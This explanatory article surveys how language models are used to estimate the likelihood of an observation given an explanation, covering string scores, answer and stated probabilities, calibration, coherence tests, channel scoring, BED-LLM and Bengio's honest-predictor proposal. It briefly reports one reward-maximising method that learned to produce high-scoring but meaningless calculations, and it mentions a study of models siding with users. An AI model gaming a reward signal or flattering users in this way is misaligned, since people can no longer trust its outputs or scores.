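# How reliably language models estimate the probability of an observation given an explanation

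## Likelihood, posterior and three ways to get a probability from a language model

In statistics, a likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given explanation of it is true. Comparing rival explanations with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, requires a likelihood for each. Some likelihoods come from records, such as a hospital's count of how many patients with a disease test positive for it, and others come from arithmetic, as with dice. But many explanations exist only as sentences, with no records behind them, and researchers have started to get likelihoods for these from large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It is hard to judge how good these likelihoods are, partly because "the probability the model gives" can mean several different things.

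### Bayes' rule and the slow computer

Write H for an explanation (statisticians say "hypothesis"), E for an observation, and P(E|H) for the probability of E if H is true. Bayes' rule is then:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, meaning how probable the explanation is before anyone takes the observation into account. P(E|H) is the likelihood. P(E) is the plausibility of the observation, or how probable it is when nobody assumes any particular explanation. What comes out, P(H|E), is the posterior: how probable the explanation is once someone has made the observation. The plausibility is an average of the likelihoods with and without the explanation, weighted by the priors:

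P(E) = P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)

Suppose a computer is slow, and somebody suggests that its fan has failed. Suppose also that 10 in every 1,000 computers have a failed fan, and 9 of those 10 are slow. Of the 990 with working fans, 297 (30 per cent) are slow for other reasons. That makes 306 slow computers, 9 of which have a failed fan, so the probability that this computer's fan has failed is 9/306, or about 0.03.

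| Quantity | For the slow computer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The fan has failed, before anyone checks the speed | 0.01 |
| Likelihood | The computer is slow, if the fan has failed | 0.90 |
| Likelihood without the explanation | The computer is slow, if the fan works | 0.30 |
| Plausibility of the observation | The computer is slow, whatever the state of the fan | 0.306 |
| Posterior | The fan has failed, given that the computer is slow | about 0.03 |

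The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and in these terms Bayes' rule becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours one explanation over another. Here it is 0.90/0.30 = 3. The prior odds of a failed fan are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds after a slow morning are 3 to 99, which is again a probability of about 0.03.

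A language model asked for the likelihood should give 0.90. A model that ignored the explanation in the prompt would give about 0.31, the probability of a slow computer in general (hypothesis neglect). One that answered the question backwards, with the probability of a failed fan in a slow computer, would give about 0.03 (inverse confusion). Both mistakes distort the posterior. If the model gives 0.31 whatever the state of the fan, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a failed fan stays at 0.01. If 0.03 replaces 0.90 in the formula, beside a correct 0.30 for working fans, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability of a failed fan drops from 0.01 to about 0.001 instead of rising to 0.03.

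In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes an AI that would weigh explanations by prior times likelihood, with neural networks estimating the probabilities. In any method of this kind, errors in the likelihood carry over to the weights. If the likelihood estimate for one explanation is half what it should be, its weight relative to each of the others is halved too.

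A conditional probability and its inverse can also differ widely in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million people died, 1.36 million of them aged 75 or over, so the probability that someone who died was a senior is 0.57. But there were 16.6 million seniors, so the probability that a senior died is only 0.082. The article also says that statisticians like to start from likelihoods because people who disagree about whether an explanation is true can still agree on how well it predicts the observation. They can do so if they know a physical probability, a frequency, or that the explanation logically entails the observation. A language model can be used to estimate the likelihood when none of these is available.

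For any one explanation, the likelihoods of all the possible observations sum to one. A computer with a failed fan, for example, is either slow (0.90) or not (0.10). The likelihoods of one observation under several explanations need not sum to one. The 0.90 and the 0.30 can sum to 1.20 because they describe different groups of computers. A full disk and a virus might each make a slow morning 90 per cent probable too.

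Rescaling likelihoods to sum to one turns them into the posteriors that follow from equal priors. For example, rescaling 0.90 and 0.30 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which are the posteriors if a failed fan and a working one were equally probable to begin with. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses this rescaling in a guessing game about animals. The model rates how well each candidate animal fits the answers so far, and the researchers rescale the ratings to sum to one, noting that this amounts to giving every animal the same prior.

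### String scores, answer probabilities and stated probabilities

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes three ways to get a probability from a language model. The paper uses GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, and arithmetic questions such as 952 − 55. The first method is to read the probability the model assigns to its own answer, the second is to read the probability it assigns to the word "True" after that answer, and the third is to have the model write down a confidence such as 61%. All three can also be used to estimate likelihoods.

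The string score is the closest to what a language model already computes. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of that exact sentence after the preceding text. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how models judge "if" sentences, includes a template for this. For the slow computer, it would read: "Context: An office worker switches on a desktop computer. Given: The computer's fan has failed. Consequence:". The researcher then calculates the probability that the next words are "The computer is slow this morning."

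The score will be far below 0.90. Seven tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of 0.008, and a longer sentence would score lower. Some of the probability also goes to other wordings of the same event, such as "The PC is sluggish today". Lin and colleagues point out that every paraphrase of a claim may have a low probability even when the claim is near certain, and that adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases is practical only for simple claims.

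*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that how often people report an event doesn't match how often it happens, a problem that adding up probabilities would not fix. The paper cites earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. People who write about failed fans may likewise mention the noise and the heat but not the slowness.

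Some of this cancels if only the likelihood ratio matters. Suppose the exact wording gets one hundredth of the total probability of all reports of a slow computer, whether the fan has failed or is working. The scores are then 0.009 and 0.003, and their ratio is still 3. But the share may differ between the two cases. A prompt about a broken fan may make technical phrasing ("the processor is throttling") more probable and the plain sentence less probable. The ratio then reflects this change in style as well as the fan's effect on the computer's speed.

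Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is one half for seven tokens with probability one half each. The result no longer depends on length, but it is also no longer the probability of the sentence. Kim and Kang (2026) used this mean in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* to measure how confident five open models were in their answers to quiz questions. The same answers scored 0.149 on average after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, so the score depends heavily on the prompt as well as the sentence.

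An answer probability avoids the problem of paraphrases by limiting the model to a short, fixed reply. The prompt might be "A computer's fan has failed. Is the computer slow this morning? (A) Yes (B) No. Answer:". The researcher reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and divides the first by their sum. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model has to see the options first. Otherwise, probability is split between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". With lettered options, the probabilities from their largest models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, matched the frequency of correct answers well on a wide range of multiple-choice questions.

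However, Wagner and Abend argue that training a system to answer correctly does not reward it for spreading its probability over the answers in proportion to how often each is true. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most accurate policy is to predict heads on every toss. In the computer example, this policy gives "Yes" a probability of 1 when the fan has failed and 0 when it works, but the true probabilities are 0.90 and 0.30. With 1 and 0 in Bayes' rule, a slow morning would make it certain that the fan has failed.

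Real models may be less extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found that models further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but that adjusting a single "temperature" setting, which flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities together, corrected most of the miscalibration on several tests. The distortion in those models was therefore at least partly regular.

A stated probability is a number that the model writes. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, ask for a best guess between 0 and 1, with the reasoning first and the number at the end. A prompt in that style would be "A computer's fan has failed. What is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the computer is slow this morning? Give your reasoning, then the number." This method works with any model that produces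 text, including commercial models whose makers don't release token probabilities. It also avoids the problem with the coin, because the accurate answer when asked for the coin's probability is 0.6. Wagner and Abend recommend the method for that reason, though they acknowledge that the numbers models write are often poorly calibrated.

Nafar and colleagues try two versions of the request, one asking about each possible outcome separately and the other asking for the whole distribution at once. Separate answers may not sum to one, in which case the researchers divide each by the total. For example, 0.85 for a slow computer and 0.25 for a normal one become 0.77 and 0.23. Asking for the whole distribution takes fewer queries, but the model generates each number based partly on those it has already written, so an early error can carry into later numbers.

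Lin's, Kadavath's and Kim's teams all measured confidence, the probability that the model's answer to a question is correct, whereas a likelihood is the probability of an event in the world. Nafar and colleagues give the example of a smoker's lifetime risk of cancer, which a medical expert might put at about 20 per cent. The expert could be 95 per cent sure of that figure, but the estimated risk would still be 20 per cent. Good calibration on quiz questions is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that a model can estimate likelihoods well.

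### Calibration, coherence and KL divergence

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events occur. If a model is well calibrated, events to which it gives a probability of 0.90 happen about 90% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions from lowest to highest into ten groups and average the gap between probability and frequency across the groups.

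A model can be perfectly calibrated without using the explanation it is given. The model that ignores the fan and gives 0.306 for every computer meets this standard, because 306 of the 1,000 computers are slow. The mean squared error, or Brier score, which Lin and colleagues also report, is stricter because it also depends on how well a model tells cases apart. But failed fans are so rare that the expected error is barely higher for the constant answer (0.212) than for the correct likelihoods (0.209). The fault becomes obvious only when we look at the ten computers with failed fans separately, since nine of them are slow and the model predicts about three.

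A model's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, which can be checked without any facts about the world. Filbry and colleagues explain coherence with bets. If exactly one of A and B must happen, and an agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, then according to those probabilities it should pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if B happens. It pays 1.10 in total and gets back 1, so it loses 0.10 whichever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

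The team looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule being tested, for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the failure rate fell to 10 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. Someone who collects a prior in one chat and a likelihood in another has reason to check that the two are consistent.

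Bayes' rule can be used to test whether a model's probabilities are coherent. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of models' tendency to side with the user, asks a model separately for the prior, the likelihood with and without the explanation, and the posterior. It then compares the stated posterior with the one calculated from the other three numbers. In the slow computer example, a model that gave a prior of 0.01, likelihoods of 0.90 and 0.30, and a posterior of 0.40 would fail, because Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 0.03.

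A model's probabilities can be coherent and still be wrong. Suppose a model gives a prior of 0.50 for a failed fan, a likelihood of 0.20 with the fan failed and 0.60 with it working, and a posterior of 0.25. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.10 divided by 0.40 is 0.25, but every number is wrong, and the model treats a slow morning as evidence that the fan is working. Filbry and colleagues therefore call calibration an external criterion, orthogonal to coherence. However, if all the probabilities equalled the true frequencies, they would also be coherent, because frequencies obey the rules of probability.

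When the true distribution is available, researchers usually want a measure of how far off a model is, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a true distribution p and a model's distribution q it is

KL(p‖q) = sum over outcomes of p × log(p/q)

and it is zero when the two are identical. With a failed fan the true probabilities are 0.90 for slow and 0.10 for not slow. A model that gives 0.80 and 0.20 has a divergence of 0.90 × log(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.20), which with natural logarithms is 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.04. For the model that ignores the explanation and gives 0.306 the figure is 0.78, and for the one that gives 0.03 it is 2.83. Nafar and colleagues use KL divergence to compare models' answers with the probability tables of eighty published Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with numbers attached.

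The divergence is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that can happen, so Filbry and colleagues raise any probability below one in a million to that floor before computing it. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them changes the 0.78 to 1.01. Filbry's team put the correct posterior first because that order penalises a model most heavily for discarding an explanation that is still plausible, which they consider a worse mistake in science than being slow to drop one that has been ruled out.

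## The case for taking the likelihood from the language model

The simplest way to get a likelihood is to take it from a language model. A model accepts any explanation that can be put into words, whether or not there are records about it, and returns a number in seconds. A stronger argument than convenience starts from how these models learn.

### What next-word training rewards

During training, a model reads real text, and for each token the training procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If tokens follow a given context with frequencies p, and the model gives them probabilities q, then

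average penalty = − sum over tokens of p × log q = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

The entropy of p measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model, so the only way to lower the average penalty is to lower the KL divergence. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies.

Suppose that in a large archive of repair notes, the words "The fan has failed and the computer is" are followed by "slow" 90 per cent of the time and by "fine" the other 10 per cent. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 receives an average penalty of 0.33. A model that ignores the fan and gives "slow" a probability of 0.306 receives 1.10, so training pushes it to take the fan into account. Exaggeration also increases the penalty, which rises to 0.69 if the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.999. Next-word training therefore avoids the problem that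 Wagner and Abend raise about training for correct answers, where the best policy is to put all the probability on the more common outcome.

A likelihood is also easier to estimate because it takes the explanation as given, so the reasoning runs from cause to effect. Someone who knows that a computer's fan has failed can work out in a few steps that the processor will get hot and slow down to cool off, making the computer slow. Going from a slow computer back to the fan is harder because it means thinking of all the other possible causes and knowing how common each one is, which estimating a likelihood doesn't require.

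*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) describes a similar difference in language models. Suppose a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." A model can easily score the whole story with "She ate a mouse" in the middle by multiplying its token probabilities from left to right. Generating the middle sentence from the beginning and the ending is much harder. To give each candidate the right probability, the model would have to divide the score of the story containing it by the total for all possible middle sentences, and there are far too many to add up.

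### Scoring a text given its label

Engineers modeled the probability of an observation given an explanation long before large language models existed. In a noisy-channel model, which goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, the received message is a garbled version of a hidden one. The receiver picks the hidden message with the highest product of prior and likelihood. Translation systems of the 1990s worked this way, treating the foreign sentence as a garbled version of the English one.

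*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to labelling texts, for example as favourable or unfavourable film reviews, using GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards. The usual method, direct scoring, gives the model the review "A three-hour cinema master class" and compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as the next words. The channel method instead starts from "It was great" and measures the probability of the whole review as a continuation, then does the same from "It was terrible". Here the label is the explanation and the review is the observation. Min and colleagues gave all labels equal priors, so the method chooses the label with the higher likelihood.

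They compared the methods on eleven sets of texts, usually with 16 labelled examples to learn from, and varied the wording of the labels and the choice of examples. With the examples placed in the prompt, the best channel method labelled 58.9 per cent of texts correctly on average, against 55.8 per cent for the best direct method, which included a correction for labels that the model favours whatever the text. With the least favourable wording and examples, the figures were 50.8 and 43.6 per cent, so the channel method's advantage grew from 3.1 points to 7.2.

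Using the examples to tune a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt, with the model itself unchanged, widened the gap. Channel scoring then averaged 61.7 per cent and direct scoring 48.4. Channel scoring also coped with labels that were missing from the examples. When the examples included only one of two labels, the tuned direct models never predicted the other and were right half the time, while the tuned channel model still reached 85.5 per cent on one set of film reviews. Direct models learn from unbalanced examples that some labels are rare or don't exist. This affects a channel model less because it scores the text given the label.

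Min and colleagues also suggest that channel scoring learns more from each example because it has to account for every word of the text. With the full training sets, though, direct methods did better.

These results are about which label scores highest. Nobody checked whether a review was three times or thirty times as probable after "great" as after "terrible". Min and colleagues also corrected the scores for length by taking the same root of every label's score for a given text, which leaves the top label unchanged but moves the ratios closer to 1. For a seven-token text, a likelihood ratio of 3 becomes 1.17.

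### Using the model's scores to find explanations

Hu and colleagues take both the prior and the likelihood from a language model, and use them to train a second model that generates explanations. They write X for the question or starting point, Z for the hidden step and Y for the outcome. In the cat story, the mouse is Z. By Bayes' rule,

P(Z|X,Y) = P(Z|X) × P(Y|X,Z) / (sum of the same product over all possible Z)

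The language model can calculate the numerator, which is the joint probability of Z and Y given X, but not the sum in the denominator.

To avoid computing the sum, Hu and colleagues start with a copy of the language model and have it generate candidates for Z. The original model's score for each complete text serves as the reward. They train the copy with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which train a model to generate each candidate in proportion to its reward, whereas most reinforcement learning would push the copy towards the candidate with the highest reward. If the training succeeds fully, the copy generates hidden steps with their posterior probabilities.

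The method worked well on small problems. With a six-billion-parameter model, a calculator and 50 worked examples, it solved 95.2 per cent of sums with three numbers, compared with 72.1 per cent for ordinary training on the examples. On sums with five numbers, which were longer than any in training, it solved 40.7 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for ordinary training. In judging whether sentences about films were subjective, it scored 71.4 per cent with only ten labelled examples, compared with 64.3 per cent for ordinary training, but ordinary training was slightly ahead with 50 examples.

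One of the comparisons also shows a weakness in the scores. Hu and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement learning method that maximises the reward, and it solved only 30.6 per cent of the three-number sums. It had learned to produce calculations that scored highly but made no sense, some of which didn't even use the calculator correctly. The researchers attribute this partly to poor calibration in the model that supplied the rewards, whose scores didn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. Sampling in proportion to the reward reduces the problem because it doesn't concentrate entirely on the highest scores. However, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves the inference but not the model's knowledge. Even a perfect sampler would reproduce the posterior implied by the model's likelihoods, including any errors in them.

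Bengio's proposal to weight explanations by prior times likelihood depends even more on the size of the likelihood. An explanation that takes L bits to write down starts with a weight proportional to 2 to the power −L, so one that is ten bits longer than its rival needs a likelihood about 1,000 times higher to reach the same weight. The likelihood also has to fall to zero when an explanation contradicts the data, since this is what eliminates false theories. And it must not be near zero for a true explanation, because Bengio considers leaving out a plausible explanation the most dangerous kind of error.

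Bengio doubts that ordinary training can achieve this. Many networks can fit the same data equally well, and training settles on one, which may give a high probability to a wrong answer where the others would have given different answers. This limits the argument from the penalty. The penalty fixes the probability of "slow" after "The fan has failed" if those words occur often in the training text. For an explanation that nobody has written down before, the model has to generalise, and a low average penalty on the training text doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

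### Twenty Questions

In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used a language model's likelihoods to play 20 Questions. A questioner model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and a second model, which is told the target, answers them. The possible targets are the explanations, and the answers are the observations.

To choose a good question, the questioner needs a joint probability for each pair of target and answer. Probability theory offers two ways to get one:

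P(H) × P(E|H) = P(E) × P(H|E)

The two sides are equal when the probabilities are coherent. For the slow computer, 0.01 × 0.90 and 0.306 × 0.0294 both equal about 0.009. But a language model produces these four numbers in response to different prompts, so they may not be consistent. If it gave a posterior of 0.40 and the correct values for the other three, the left side would still be 0.009 but the right side would be 0.122. Anyone who builds a joint model out of a language model therefore has to decide which pair of numbers to trust.

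Choudhury and colleagues chose prior times likelihood, because of how they pick questions. For each possible question they calculate

expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the target is known

They illustrate this with a game in which the questioner already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" is a good question because the answer is uncertain now (0.97 bits) but would be nearly certain for any particular person (0.17 bits), so the gain is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is a bad question. The answer is about as uncertain (0.89 bits), but knowing who the person is would hardly reduce that uncertainty (0.88 bits), so the gain is only 0.01 bits.

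The second term of the formula is calculated directly from the likelihoods. The questioner needs actual probabilities for this term, but only a sample of plausible targets for the prior. Starting from the posterior would reverse this, and the questioner would need reliable probabilities for the targets. The researchers think that a language model's probabilities are much more meaningful for a choice between "yes" and "no" than for a name or a paragraph of text, where the probability is split among different wordings. They therefore prefer prior times likelihood when explanations are more complex than answers.

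By the same reasoning, the other pairing would probably be better when the answers are more complex. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses from a page of notes has simple explanations and a complex observation. The success of likelihoods in 20 Questions is therefore weaker evidence for such cases.

Starting from the prior also let the researchers replace the model's own prior, which was poor. When they asked the model 200 times for a famous person consistent with the first two answers, most of the replies were one of a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh. So they asked for a varied list and filtered it using the likelihood. For every candidate, the model gives the probability of each answer received so far, and the program discards the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. In one game, the model listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks even though the answerer had already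 said that the person was male, and the filter removed them. Surviving candidates all get equal weight and carry over to the next turn.

The filter is much cruder than Bayes' rule. If one candidate gives each of five answers a probability of 0.95 and another gives each 0.25, Bayes' rule favours the first by about 800 to 1, but the filter keeps both and treats them as equally probable. This part of the method therefore only needs each likelihood to be on the correct side of 0.2.

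On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting, in which the model simply asks whatever question it generates next. The researchers also changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which of them mattered. These are the success rates, in per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 100 targets of each kind:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
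| Direct prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Filtered candidates, question that splits them most evenly | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Full method without the second entropy term | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Full method with P(E) times posterior | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| Full method without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full method (BED-LLM) | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Much of the gain comes from keeping a list of candidates that fit the answers and splitting it evenly, which needs only rough likelihoods. But including the second entropy term raises the score on celebrities from 64 to 86 per cent, and that term helps only if the model can distinguish questions with clear answers from questions with uncertain ones. This is good evidence that intermediate likelihoods such as 0.6 are informative. Replacing prior times likelihood with the other pairing lowered the score by between 23 and 38 points with this model.

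Choudhury and colleagues' likelihood prompt gives the model only the target and the question. When they added the earlier questions and answers, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons. When the targets were celebrities, the open model Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 84 to 70 per cent.

However, it's easier to get the likelihoods right in this game than in the real world. In some of the tests, the questioner and the answerer are copies of the same model. The likelihood is then the model's prediction of its own answer, and the two will usually match even if both are wrong about the animal. The advantage held up when a different model gave the answers. It also held up in a second task, where the questioner had to learn someone's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions, but language models played the film fans too.

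### Whether the scores fit Bayes' rule

If a model's string scores are to serve as likelihoods, they should at least agree with how the model's other probabilities change. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with a measure they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, or BCC. It compares two candidate explanations, c₁ and c₂, before and after a piece of evidence x:

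expected update = log [ P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂) ]

observed update = log [ P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

BCC = correlation between the expected and observed updates

Every probability here also depends on the topic and a short stretch of earlier conversation. The odds form of Bayes' rule implies that the two updates would always be equal for a perfectly coherent model.

One topic is novelists. For the prior, the researchers give the model a remark about literary styles followed by "My favourite author is", and read the probability that "Jane Austen" comes next. For the likelihood, they extend the text to "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading" and score the words "social observers". For the posterior, they swap the two sentences and score the author's name again. They repeat this for William Shakespeare. If "social observers" is five times as probable after Austen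 as after Shakespeare, the expected update is log 5, or 1.61. If the odds of Austen over Shakespeare only double when the preference comes first, the observed update is log 2, or 0.69.

GPT-4o wrote the test items for ten topics, each with at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. This produced 6,460 comparisons. The team ran them on base models, which are trained only to predict the next word, from five families and with up to about 14 billion parameters. The table gives the smaller and larger model that the paper reports for each family.

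| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update gradient | Updates in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
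| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

The BCC was positive for every model and rose with size (its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, but the trends for the other two and for length of training were not statistically significant. If the pattern continues, today's much larger models should be more coherent still, though Imran and colleagues warn against assuming this, and they didn't test any models further trained on instructions or human feedback. A 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect the results differ because the studies used different measures. Measures based on the size of the error can favor vague models, since a model that gave every token the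 same probability would have expected and observed updates of zero, and so no error.

The last two columns are less encouraging for using the scores as likelihoods. With Llama 3.1 8B, about a quarter of the observed updates went in the opposite direction to the string scores. The update gradient is the slope of the best-fit line for observed updates plotted against expected ones. It should be 1, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.457. At that slope, when the string scores favour one author by ten to one, the odds between the two names shift by a factor of only about 2.9.

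This shortfall may arise because the string scores are too extreme or because the models update too little. In the first case, the evidence might favour Austen by only about three to one, but the score multiplies small differences in phrasing over many tokens until the ratio reaches ten. In the second, the ratio of ten is right and the odds should have shifted tenfold. Both cases produce the same gradient, but only the first is a fault in the likelihoods, so someone taking likelihoods from the model would need to know which is true. Random scatter in the scores would also lower the gradient. The gradient was lower for evidence to which the models gave lower probabilities, which is consistent with the scores being too extreme but doesn't prove it, and Imran and colleagues leave the cause open.

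The BCC is a correlation, so it wouldn't change if every expected update were ten times as large. The study also measures only coherence, so a model that consistently linked social observation with Shakespeare instead of Austen could score just as well.

### What people write and what happens

The main objection to this approach is that a language model predicts what people write after someone has stated an explanation, while a likelihood is how probable an observation is if the explanation is true. The argument from next-word training doesn't answer this objection, because that training rewards a model for matching the frequencies of words. Even a model with zero KL divergence from the text it learned from could give the wrong likelihood for an event.

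One reason is that people choose which facts to mention, as with the bananas in Wagner and Abend's example. Hardly anyone writes that a computer's fan is working unless they are trying to find out what is wrong with the computer. Suppose that 85 per cent of the computers described in text as having working fans are slow, but only 30 per cent of computers with working fans are slow in reality. Suppose also that 90 per cent of computers with failed fans are slow, both in text and in reality. A model that has learned the text perfectly will then give a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, instead of 3, and will treat slowness as almost no evidence about the fan. A better model or more text of the same kind wouldn't correct this error.

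People who take likelihoods from language models can reply that the writers had seen the computers, and that predicting what they wrote takes a good deal of knowledge about how computers behave. This is true, and it probably explains why the likelihoods work as well as they do in 20 Questions. But the likelihoods could still be far from the real frequencies, and researchers who checked token probabilities have often found them inaccurate.

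Bengio agrees with the objection when it comes to ordinary language models. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that one can only ask such a model whether a person would respond in a particular way. A prompt can change what kind of person the model imitates, but the reply is still what that person would say, and people can be mistaken or deceptive. He proposes changing the training data so that a model can distinguish what someone said from what is true.

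*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. Before training, a program rewrites every source in one of two forms. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements appear as facts, for example "The Earth orbits the Sun". Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that somebody said something. One example records that the Flat Earth Society, in a 2025 FAQ, described the Earth as always accelerating upward. That record is true whether or not the claim is, because the society did make it.

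The model then has to explain these records. Whenever someone asserts a claim, the possible explanations must include the claim's being true, so the model has to give a probability to the claim itself as well as to the act of making it. A thousand people saying that the Earth is flat would not make a flat Earth probable if a group with a shared false belief accounts better for everything else in the data. In a talk, Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, put the aim simply: users could put their questions in the factual form and find out what the AI "really thinks", rather than what a human would say. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

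For the slow computer, this means separating two likelihoods. If people's reports depend only on whether the computer is slow, then

P(report of slowness | failed fan) = P(report | slow) × P(slow | failed fan) + P(report | not slow) × P(not slow | failed fan)

Suppose that one in 20 owners of a slow computer reports it, and one in 1,000 owners reports slowness when the computer is fine. The probability of a report, given the explanation, is then 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 0.10, or about 0.045. For the slowness itself, the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs is 0.90. An ordinary language model learns from the reports and gives a probability for words, whereas Bengio's model would have a separate variable for whether the computer is slow, which one could query directly.

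But reports alone don't determine the 0.90. If only 45 per cent of computers with failed fans were slow, but one owner in ten reported it, the probability of a report would again be about 0.045. To decide between the two accounts, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the directly observed facts in the data. They also assume that a single fact that explains what many different sources say will be favoured over a separate story for each source, and that the model will carry the distinction between facts and reports over to subjects where it has seen few facts. They present these assumptions as needing experimental confirmation.

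The reply also doesn't show that existing models' likelihoods are reliable. Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pre-trained language model, and they list requirements for the program that rewrites the data but don't provide a finished algorithm. When an audience member at the talk asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said that the factual statements might drift from their ordinary meaning during training. He suggested testing for this by comparing the meanings with those in a normal language model.

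## The case for computing the likelihood outside the language model

A language model can be good at thinking of explanations but bad at assigning numbers to them, so some researchers have it propose explanations in words and compute the likelihood separately. A program, or the model itself, works out what each explanation predicts, and a fixed formula turns the correct and incorrect predictions into a likelihood. The result depends on what happened rather than on how people write about it, which avoids the main objection to string scores, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

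### Rules in words, checked by code

Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, built a system of this kind to play Zendo, a game in which the player tries to find a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks, for example that some of the blocks touch. The player sees one arrangement that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns after each one whether it follows the rule. At the end, the player classifies eight new arrangements.

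In this system, GPT-4 Turbo proposes rules as sentences, such as "There must be a blue block". The older GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into a short program that reads a description of an arrangement and answers yes or no. Many everyday rules, like "birds fly", hold only most of the time, so the likelihood allows for exceptions:

P(arrangement passes | H) = δ if the program answers yes, and 1 − ε if it answers no

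Both δ and ε are probabilities that the rule is right. Setting both to 1 gives a "hard" rule, which a single wrong prediction eliminates. For "fuzzy" rules, the researchers average the likelihood over a range of values centred on 0.7 for δ and 0.9 for ε. At those central values, an arrangement passes with probability 0.7 if the program answers yes and 0.1 if it answers no. The prior favours rules with fewer words.

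There are too many possible sentences to score, so the system keeps a small set of candidates, called particles, and updates it after every experiment. It first has the language model make small changes to the candidates with the lowest likelihoods. It then reweights the candidates using the prior and the likelihood of all the results so far, drops those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. In one game, "There must be a blue block" stayed in the set until an arrangement with a blue block touching a green one failed. The model then changed the rule to require a blue block touching a red one. The system also uses the remaining candidates to help choose the next experiment by expected information gain, as in BED-LLM.

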